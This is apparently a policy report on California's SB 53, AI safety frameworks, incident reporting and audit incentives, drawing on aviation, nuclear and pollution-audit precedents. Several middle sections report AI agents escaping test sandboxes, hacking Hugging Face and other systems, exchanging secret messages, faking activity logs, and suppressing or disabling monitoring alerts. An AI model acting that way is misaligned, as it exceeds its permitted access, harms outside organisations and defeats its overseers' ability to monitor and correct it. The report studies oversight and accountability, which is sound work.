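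Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while less careful ones carried on. But its new condition is almost the same as the behaviour that causes the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where the leading team takes fewer precautions when rivals are close.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, called its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Critics have a strong argument that a pledge to stop gives little protection if it lapses when rivals are close, because that is when a developer has the most to lose by stopping and the pledge is most useful. The company's defenders can answer that withdrawing a promise openly was better than leaving it in place and breaking it later. Both could be right, because the policy may now describe more accurately what Anthropic would do, and those actions may be riskier.

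The change took effect less than eight weeks after SB 53 did. One explanation is that lawyers removed a promise that had just become enforceable. The timing alone can't establish this, because competition between developers was also increasing and Anthropic's stated reason concerned its rivals. Anthropic had written a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53 and treated the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The duty to comply with a published framework may therefore not have covered the pause pledge, though the ban on false statements could still have applied.

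Comparing many promises at many companies would give better evidence. A researcher could list every commitment in each framework at the end of 2025, mark which ones an outsider could check, and see which remained a year later. If SB 53 caused a retreat, checkable promises should have disappeared faster than vague ones, and faster from documents the law covers than from voluntary ones. If competition was the cause, promises that delay releases should have disappeared first, wherever they appeared. The pause pledge was a promise in a voluntary document that could have delayed releases, which fits competition somewhat better.

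A company that keeps the two documents separate can put its ambitious commitments in the voluntary policy, where breaking them carries less legal risk, and modest ones in the document that the state can enforce. If a legislature then repealed SB 53, the ambitious commitments would be no weaker than before, because the law had done little to support them.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and as a precaution treated it as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke SB 53. It argued that the framework required safeguards to prevent a model at that level from acting against its developer's wishes, for example by deceiving the developer, and that OpenAI released the model without them.

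OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework required those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it had no evidence the model had reached that level of independence. It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

So the argument was about the meaning of a passage that OpenAI had written and could rewrite. In contract disputes, courts often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it, which gives drafters a reason to be clear. SB 53 doesn't require courts to read frameworks the same way. If courts accept any reasonable reading that a developer offers after the event, the developer will be safer with an ambiguous framework than with a clear one.

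The allegation still shows that publication has some benefit. Midas could make a specific argument only because OpenAI had published both a framework with capability levels and its rating of the model. But the group could not take that argument to court under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. An allegation that the state doesn't pursue can do some damage to a developer's reputation, but it leaves the meaning of the framework unsettled, and the next developer to read the framework will learn that ambiguity is useful.

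### Are developers becoming more open?

Frameworks are only part of what developers publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to how people use their models. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in the first edition in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

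The fall exaggerates how much developers withdrew. The researchers rewrote many of the questions for 2025 and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. They had also asked companies to prepare their own reports, and they had to gather the information themselves for the six that didn't. A company that helps to compile its own entry will usually score higher, because it knows where the answers are. These are the falls that Wan and colleagues list for companies scored in both years:

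| Company | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Who gathered the information in 2025 | Signed the EU Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | −2 | The company | Yes |
| Anthropic | −5 | The researchers | Yes |
| Google | −6 | The company | Yes |
| OpenAI | −14 | The company | Yes |
| Meta | −29 | The company | No |
| Mistral | −37 | The researchers | Yes |

Missing company reports may explain part of Mistral's fall, but they can't explain the falls of Meta and OpenAI, which prepared their own reports. Harder questions might explain those. The clearest evidence that companies really withdrew information comes from particular facts they stopped disclosing. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but no longer did a year later.

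Scores rose between 2023 and 2024, after the researchers asked companies to fill in a report for the 2024 edition. Companies scored in both years published new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 questions, though no law required them to. Much of the improvement seems to have disappeared a year later, but the questions had changed, so it is impossible to say how much. Disclosure that depends on requests from outside researchers probably lasts only if the researchers keep asking and the companies keep caring about the result.

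Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that didn't, but this is weak evidence that the Code made them more open. The Commission published the Code in July 2025 and Wan and colleagues had finished scoring by October, so signatories had little time to change. Companies that were already more open may also have been more willing to sign. Most of the difference came from information about how models reach and affect users, such as usage policies, and little came from the risk assessments at the centre of the Code. Among the companies in the table whose scores fell, the five signatories lost about 13 points on average and Meta, which didn't sign, lost 29. But one non-signatory is too few for a comparison, and Mistral, which signed, fell furthest.

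Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid ranking very low but gain little from ranking high. Developers could easily treat safety frameworks the same way, each writing one just good enough to escape criticism. The standard would then depend on what their rivals had published.

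The 2025 scores are most useful as a baseline because the researchers completed them before SB 53 applied. An edition scored in late 2026 would be the first to cover a year under the law. Its average score might still barely change, since many questions concern training data, computing power and economic effects, which SB 53 does not cover. The relevant test would be whether scores rose on the questions about risks and safeguards and stayed flat on the others. Comparing the two groups would also account for the general trend in each company's openness.

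### What California accuses OpenAI of misstating

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. The case followed a July attack in which OpenAI's experimental AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI endangered the public and misled it about the company's precautions. No court has ruled on the allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

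The part about misleading the public concerns OpenAI's assurances about how it tests and monitors models. Bonta sets these against what he says happened:

| What OpenAI told the public, according to the state | What the state alleges |
| --- | --- |
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs, for weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped the test environment |
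| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later |
| Its test environments were secure enough to stop models breaking out | It lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing |

Bonta adds that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK explains that these are losses of control that OpenAI itself reported to his office, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number is relevant to the claim that OpenAI misled the public because, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), it is higher than anything OpenAI had disclosed.

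Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI itself. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These admissions help show that the safeguards were weak, but to prove deception, the state must also show that OpenAI's earlier statements gave the public a different impression.

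OpenAI's public reply is mostly about what it has done since July. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), a spokesperson lists a technical report, a separate independent report, notices to the affected organisations, stronger safeguards and a system for disclosing further incidents. The company also objects that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

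The second point could help OpenAI defend its safety precautions, because a court might hesitate to call them unreasonable if the whole industry had the same trouble. It helps less against a claim of deception, because a false statement that tests are under constant oversight is still false if rivals supervise their tests poorly too. OpenAI's better defence may be that words such as "robust" express an opinion. Courts generally treat vague praise as sales talk, but they treat a statement such as "staff watch every test" as a claim of fact.

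The effect of the case therefore depends largely on the exact words a judge considers. If fairly general assurances about oversight can count as deceptive, vague wording will protect developers less than their lawyers hope. If only precise claims can, every developer will have another reason to avoid making them.

### Why the state did not need SB 53

According to its title page, the lawsuit is brought under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance, not under SB 53. An SB 53 violation could still enter the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and an "unlawful" practice can include a breach of another statute. But the claims Bonta has emphasised don't depend on SB 53.

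SB 53 would have suited this case poorly. It bans false statements about catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could have argued that a statement about test environments did not concern a risk large enough to meet the statute's definition. The Unfair Competition Law has no such threshold. The remedy under SB 53 is also a fine, whereas Bonta wants to change how the company works. The suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026).

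The nuisance claim doesn't require a misleading statement. Under California law, a public nuisance affects a community or a considerable number of people, and the state argues that unsafe testing does so by exposing outside computer systems to attack. If that argument succeeds, a developer that published nothing about its safeguards could still be liable for dangerous testing, even though its silence would protect it from the other claim.

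The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so it would need 400 violations to match one maximum fine under SB 53. The total could still be large, depending on how a court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. In this case a court might count only a few blog posts, or it might count the many customers who relied on them. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, which could cost it far more than the penalties.

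### What deception law would preserve if SB 53 fell

These powers are older than SB 53 and would remain if the legislature repealed it. In September 2025, before the governor signed the law, Bonta warned OpenAI about the safety of children who used ChatGPT. He told The San Francisco Standard that "all consumer protection laws apply" to the company (*California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025). Other states have similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under its deceptive and unfair trade practices act and other general laws, and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) puts the possible penalty at $10,000 per violation. That case concerns harm to chatbot users, but the same kind of law could apply to a false claim about catastrophic risk.

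If a developer left its framework online after a repeal but quietly stopped the outside tests it described, an attorney general could still sue. To stop the tests without that risk, the developer would have to change the text, which others might notice. This gives a company that wants to keep publishing its framework a reason to keep running the tests too.

Deception law protects against broken promises less than SB 53 does, because it deals mainly with misleading statements. Suppose a developer sincerely promises in January to test every model for four weeks, then under pressure in June tests one model for only two weeks. The developer may not have misled anyone in January, but SB 53 makes the shorter test a violation in itself. Without SB 53, the state would probably have to show that the developer never meant to keep the promise, or that it left the promise published after abandoning it.

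A developer could also stop making statements. The lawsuit against OpenAI gives companies some reason to do this, since the state has used the company's own disclosures against it. But Bonta has also made OpenAI's secrecy part of his public case, accusing it of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. A subpoena, however, follows only after something has gone wrong and the state has noticed, so this pressure does not protect routine disclosure.

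SB 53 and deception law therefore depend on each other. SB 53 makes developers publish statements on a list of subjects, and deception law adds to the penalties for making false ones. If SB 53 were repealed, deception law would keep its full force only over companies that kept publishing specific statements. In Britain, the quarterly reports that companies kept publishing after the reporting requirement was repealed stayed vague.

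Enforcement would still depend on politics, because the Attorney General decides whether to bring a case for the state, and California has a great deal of money at stake. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital connected to the industry in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, after a highly publicised attack. A later attorney general might be less willing to act over a safeguard that had lapsed without visible harm.

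Private lawsuits could fill part of the gap. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes a public-interest law nonprofit's suit against OpenAI over the same attack, also in a California court. Such a suit can continue even if the attorney general loses interest. But private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when a developer has weakened a safeguard but no accident has followed.

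The most lasting result of the California case could be a court order requiring OpenAI to monitor its agents and secure its test environments. Whether a judge imposed the order or OpenAI agreed to it in a settlement, it would stay in force after a repeal of SB 53 until it expired or a court changed it. A judge could punish a breach without the state having to prove deception again. But the order would bind only OpenAI, so its rivals could keep weaker safeguards, which would give OpenAI a reason to ask the court to relax the terms.

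## Does reporting to government make developers more careful?

The confidential reporting duties in SB 53 have had little visible effect so far. California's officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the July attack on Hugging Face, the best-known AI incident of the year. They gave no count when asked in August about the reports they had received. Older reporting systems in aviation and nuclear power suggest that private reports can help an industry learn from its mistakes. But those systems gave people a reason to be candid and shared the lessons with others who might repeat the mistake, while SB 53 does little of either.

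### How a private report could change conduct

A developer that must report incidents needs a way to find them, so it has to record what its models do and have staff who respond to alerts. These systems could prevent harm even if no official read the reports, because a developer that notices an escaped model within an hour can shut it down.

SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. Suppose one developer reads all its test logs and finds four reportable incidents a year, while another reads a tenth of its logs and usually finds none. Both comply, but the second has less to explain. The duty to report encourages a developer to look harder mainly when it expects someone else to find an incident first.

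Officials could also learn from the reports, though the law requires little detail. According to the text of the statute on CounselStack, the reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The form doesn't have to cover the cause or how the developer fixed it, so officials could count incidents without knowing how to prevent more of them.

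Reports could also alert one developer to a failure that another has already had. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't name other developers as recipients. Cal OES could presumably still issue a general warning, though nothing in the section requires it to.

Large developers must summarise any assessments they have made of risk from internal use every three months, whether or not there has been an accident. Whoever writes the summary may notice that nobody has assessed a new use. But American factories made no measurable cuts in carbon emissions while they reported to the EPA in private, which is a reason to doubt that confidential summaries alone make developers much more careful.

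### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

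The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports as a neutral party. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names from the reports and sends out alerts about hazards. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and the FAA can still record that a violation took place.

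NASA's aviation reporting system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so people clearly trust it enough to use it. It is harder to say how many accidents it has prevented. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, radar and training also improved, and no comparable group of American pilots went without the system. NASA warns that report counts can't be used to measure how often a hazard occurs, because reporting is voluntary. Most of the evidence that the system prevents accidents consists of particular hazards that somebody fixed after an alert.

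SB 53 offers developers no such immunity. A large developer would gain little from protection against the law's $1 million fine and far more from protection against damages claims, but the latter would leave victims uncompensated. It would also be hard to limit immunity to accidents. A misheard instruction is plainly accidental, but the Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. OpenAI did not intend it, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the company had deliberately switched off safety filters for the test that led to it.

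### Peer pressure between nuclear plants

The nuclear industry also missed a warning. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, but recovered in time. An engineer at the reactor's designer urged the company to send clearer instructions to other plants. It had not done so by March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same error, and the reactor core partly melted.

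Nuclear companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. INPO analyses failures at each plant and sends the lessons to the others. It also sends teams of reviewers, some borrowed from rival companies, to inspect and grade each plant. It keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where the heads of badly run plants have to face their peers. The industry's insurer also uses the grades to set premiums.

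Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the standard account. The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so each had a reason to care about the worst operator. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. The whole decline can't be credited to INPO, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also tightened its rules after the accident, and every American operator had joined INPO, which left no non-members for comparison.

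Rees found that peer pressure worked partly because the NRC backed it. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years without getting the changes it wanted. The NRC shut the plant down in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and the company's leaders left the following year. Companies that run nuclear plants must also report significant events to the NRC, including the cause and the planned correction, and the NRC publishes most of these reports.

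Even this combination can miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it. The plant's operator had given the NRC false information about its earlier inspections, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. The NRC had inspectors stationed at the plant, while Cal OES has none at any developer.

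AI developers have some stake in each other's safety, since a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all. But they also compete, so a developer that explains exactly how its monitoring failed may be helping a direct rival. By contrast, American power companies in the 1980s were mostly regional monopolies, so a company could help another's plant without losing customers.

### Telling the people whose data leaked

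California was also the first state to require organizations to tell people when their personal data has been stolen, under a law that took effect in July 2003. In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint notified about 35,000 Californians of a breach, then notified about 110,000 people elsewhere after officials in other states objected. Other states soon passed their own laws, and by 2018 all 50 had one.

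In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared states before and after the laws were adopted, which happened at different times in different states. Using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6 per cent on average. In an earlier version with fewer years of data, the estimated effect was below 2 per cent and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

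The estimate depends on victims complaining, and people may be more likely to complain after receiving a breach letter, which would make the laws look less effective than they were. The study also can't separate the effect of companies protecting data better from the effect of customers protecting themselves, perhaps by freezing their credit. Companies did have a direct reason to improve, because California's law applied only to unencrypted data and they could avoid sending the letters by encrypting their files.

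SB 53 contains no similar duty to tell victims. A developer whose agents break into another company's systems might have to report this to the state, but the act doesn't require it to tell the company. The four systems compare as follows:

| System | Who receives the report | Who else learns of it | Protection for whoever reports | Evidence of an effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA | Airlines and the FAA, without names | No fine or suspension for most accidental violations | Particular hazards fixed; no measured effect on accidents |
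| INPO | An industry body | Other nuclear operators | Grades kept from the public | Far fewer unplanned shutdowns, but no comparison group |
| Breach notification | People whose data leaked, often state officials too | Usually the press | None, but encryption can remove the duty | About 6% less identity theft from breaches |
| SB 53 incident reports | Cal OES | Other officials; an anonymised yearly report | Exempt from records requests; no immunity | None yet |

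### Would SB 53 have caught the incidents of 2026?

Several AI systems gained unauthorised access to outside computers in 2026, and these incidents are a practical test of the law's definitions. In this table, "discovery" means the date the developer learned what its system had done.

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Government told | Made public | Reportable under SB 53? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
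| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | OpenAI says it contacted authorities; date unclear | 16 July by Hugging Face, then by OpenAI | No, according to Cal OES, but arguable |
| AI agents access an Australian Medicare portal | June | Unclear | 10 September | Unclear | Probably not |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Late July | Unclear | 30 July | No |
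| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | May | Unclear | Unclear | 4 September, by Reuters | No, according to Mission Local |

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the company's discovery of the break-in to 20 July, four days after Hugging Face described it. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack without OpenAI's help. If the attack had been reportable, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, but the company announced its role well before then.

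The Anthropic incidents also went unnoticed for months before anyone had a duty to report them. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces them to badly configured tests going back to April. An Anthropic manager told legislators that the company found them by reviewing about 141,000 test logs after OpenAI's announcement, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). A duty to monitor tests might have helped, but a shorter reporting deadline wouldn't have, because Anthropic went public within days of starting its review. OpenAI itself called for a stronger SB 53 in August, according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026).

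In the Australian case, the government learned of the June access ten to fourteen weeks after it happened. SB 53 would probably not have shortened the delay, because looking into a health portal doesn't injure anybody, and even if the incident were reportable, Cal OES's list of permitted recipients includes no foreign government.

The Hugging Face attack is the hardest case to classify. KQED describes SB 53 as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists the same kinds. Both leave out the law's fourth definition of an incident, which covers some cases where a model deceives its developer outside a test designed to elicit deception, even if nobody is hurt.

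Some of the facts fit this definition. OpenAI's agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to a METR investigation described by Mission Local. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, so it may not count as one designed to elicit deception of the company running it. The attack must also have shown materially increased catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgment. It caused far less than $1 billion in damage, but the definition concerns the risk the behaviour reveals, and around 700 agents had joined an attack that no human ordered.

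Jonathan Snow, who runs Cal OES's homeland security division, told the Assembly on 10 August that the attack did not meet the threshold, but he didn't explain which part of the definition it failed to meet. METR did not publish its findings about the agents' behaviour until 26 August, so he may not have known about the faked logs. In a September statement to Mission Local, a spokesperson did not revise the decision and said that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

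This reading could matter more than the missing report. If developers conclude that even an attack like this one falls outside the fourth definition, they have little reason to report milder deception. Cal OES would then have narrowed the duty without a vote in the Legislature, and a later head of the office could widen it again the same way.

The Anthropic incidents fall more clearly outside the law. The company's manager said its models had not broken out of their test environment, because an outside evaluator had left the internet connection open by mistake. One of the models also wasn't a frontier model, and SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving non-frontier models. New York's 72-hour deadline would not have changed any of these results, because its law uses the same four definitions.

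Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Staff at the California State Assembly had described SB 53's reporting mechanism as a way to make sure officials track severe or high-risk events, but in the first large test, officials relied on voluntary announcements.

### What has California received?

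Snow acknowledged at the August hearing that the information about the incidents had come from voluntary public disclosure, not from a reporting obligation. When the privacy committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked whether the state's portal had received any reports, he replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents and repeated that OpenAI's case had not met the threshold. Bauer-Kahan said the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

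Bauer-Kahan also told the hearing that a loss of control had to threaten 50 people or $1 billion in damage to be reportable. The statute's threshold is lower, since a loss of control that injures one person is reportable. Bauer-Kahan chairs the committee responsible for the law, so a developer's staff could misread the threshold too. Snow said that his office had briefed developers on their obligations after the incidents and was still writing its procedures for handling a serious report.

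His answer left open whether any developer had filed a summary of internal-use risk. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page offers a secure portal for these summaries and repeats the default three-month schedule. Five large developers following that schedule would have filed about fifteen summaries by October. The yearly report that begins in 2027 is only required to cover incidents, so legislators could receive it and still not know whether the summaries had arrived.

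On that schedule, OpenAI would have filed twice before the attack on Hugging Face. If its summaries described the weakness in its test environment, the warning did not lead to a fix in time. If they didn't, OpenAI either missed the risk or left it out. One failure can't show that the reporting duty never works, because the public would not hear about an accident that a summary had helped prevent.

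### What could developers disclose about internal use?

SB 53 doesn't specify what an internal-use summary must contain. In April 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed a list of questions covering the models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They recommend that developers start with four items, which they judge to be useful and fairly safe to disclose:

- which worrying behaviours the developer watches for, and what it plans to do if it sees them;
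- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models;
- what safeguards it applies to internal models;
- what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how.

The last item would be especially useful for measuring lasting change, because developers would report a number as well as a procedure. If the share of a developer's changes reviewed by humans fell from 90 per cent to 40 per cent, anyone with both reports could see it. A developer could still inflate the figure by counting a quick glance as a review, so under the proposal developers would also report the method.

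Charnock and colleagues favour a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. A section in a system card would be more convenient, but it could miss internal work that isn't tied to a particular release, and it would disappear if the company stopped publishing system cards. They suggest publishing a short version and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

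They expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a company lists its internal models and sets up the reporting. Later reports would cost comparatively little for a developer that already documents its tests. In the model of persistence described earlier, high initial costs and low later costs make a practice more likely to survive a repeal. But only the reporting might survive, because human review of every important change gets more expensive as AI systems write more of the code.

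The proposal might not have exposed the problem behind the Hugging Face attack. It covers models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research or evaluating other models. One of the attacking models was an experimental prototype that OpenAI was testing. A company could reasonably decide that a model under test isn't yet doing such work and leave it out. It is also unclear whether "internal use" in SB 53 includes testing, and Cal OES could settle this by stating in its guidance that it does.

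Charnock and colleagues also concede that outsiders would find the reports hard to verify, but argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead because a written record could expose them later. That seems optimistic for a confidential record, which might come to light only after an accident or a lawsuit.

### Candour, publicity and a hostile regulator

The strongest argument for confidentiality is that publicity can discourage a company from looking for problems. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's concern that developers may avoid examining their own governance closely if they must publish what they find. California's suit against OpenAI gives companies another reason for caution, because the state used incidents that OpenAI had reported to it.

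Publicity produced the clearest change in developers' conduct in 2026. Anthropic searched its logs because OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face attack, then stopped running tests with open internet access. A private report under SB 53 would have warned Anthropic only if an official had decided to pass the warning on. An OpenAI witness told the August hearing that the company had halted the evaluations involved and completely redesigned its test environment. OpenAI might have redesigned its tests without publicity, since it had just lost control of its own agents.

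Developers could disclose an incident without publishing instructions for repeating it. Organizations already do this when they notify people that their data was stolen but don't explain how to break into the database. An AI developer could similarly announce within days that its agents had entered an outside system, and give the technical cause only to a regulator and to other developers who run similar tests. The embarrassment would still give it some reason not to look for incidents. A duty to monitor tests would reduce that temptation, as long as somebody checked that developers complied.

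A regulator that dislikes the rule can weaken confidential reporting more easily than public notice, since it can quietly interpret the threshold narrowly or leave reports unread. Because the reports are exempt from public records requests, campaigners could not sue for them as they did for employers' injury summaries. Reports to legislators may have parts removed as trade secrets, according to LAist. A breach letter is harder to suppress because it goes straight to the people affected, who can complain to a journalist, a lawyer or their own state's attorney general.

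Confidential reporting can last for decades if someone other than the regulator runs it. NASA has collected pilots' reports since 1976 and INPO has reviewed nuclear plants since 1979, under administrations of both parties. Their independence also protects candour when a regulator hostile to the companies might search the reports for violations to punish. But both programs still depend on a regulator. Pilots value the immunity they get for reporting because the FAA can suspend them, and INPO relied on the NRC to shut down the Peach Bottom plant.

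Cal OES is part of the Governor's office, so its interest in the reports could change after an election. It has begun to build expertise, and a co-author of the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* now works there, but a new governor could reassign the staff who have it. Publishing the number of incident reports and internal-use summaries it receives each quarter would make neglect easier to spot. If the number of summaries fell to zero while developers were still using frontier models, outsiders would know that either developers had stopped filing them or Cal OES had stopped counting them.

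## Can audits and whistleblower protection keep disclosures honest?

Audits can make companies' reports much more honest, but how much depends largely on who chooses and pays the auditor. In an experiment in India, auditors hired by the factories they inspected wrongly passed about 29 of every 100 pollution readings. When researchers assigned the auditors and paid them from a separate fund, the figure fell to about 5. Under most of the new arrangements for AI, the developer both chooses and pays the auditor. Employees are a second check, and their legal protection may last longer than a voluntary audit.

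Readers of a safety framework usually can't see whether the developer did what it promised. A developer might promise four weeks of outside testing in its framework and later claim four weeks in its transparency report, but both statements come from the developer itself. If California's allegations against OpenAI are true, outsiders had little chance of noticing that its agents were escaping from tests until the agents attacked another company.

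An auditor can check such claims, but it also depends on its clients for income. Suppose an audit firm's only clients are four developers, each paying $2 million a year. A harsh report could cost it a quarter of its income if that client leaves, and more if others follow. A lenient report costs it nothing unless someone later proves the report wrong. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. There are so few large developers that an AI auditor would depend heavily on each client.

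### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Plants in the experiment had to hire a private audit firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollution in waste water and chimney gases. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could bar audit firms that filed false reports, and it could close plants that exceeded pollution limits or have their electricity cut off.

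Yet plants paid only about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about $800. Some auditors could charge so little because they apparently skipped some of the samples.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities, chose about half at random, and changed four things for that half:

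- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

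The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at some of these plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

Audits under the old system were very unreliable. For airborne particles, the auditors reported that 93 per cent of the plants met the legal limit and that 73 per cent were in a narrow band just below it. When the colleges measured the same pollutant, they found that 59 per cent of the plants were over the limit. The auditors seem to have written down numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

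The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent across all the pollutants. Several audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. This is strong evidence that the incentives mattered, since the same firms reported differently under each system. Some false reporting remained, as assigned auditors still placed 39 per cent of particle readings just under the limit, while the back-checks found only 14 per cent there.

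About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues surveyed both groups and found that the plants with assigned auditors also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. For a common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 61 milligrams per litre, at plants where the average was 191 and the limit was 30.

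The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports therefore changed behaviour mainly at plants that expected the regulator to act on them.

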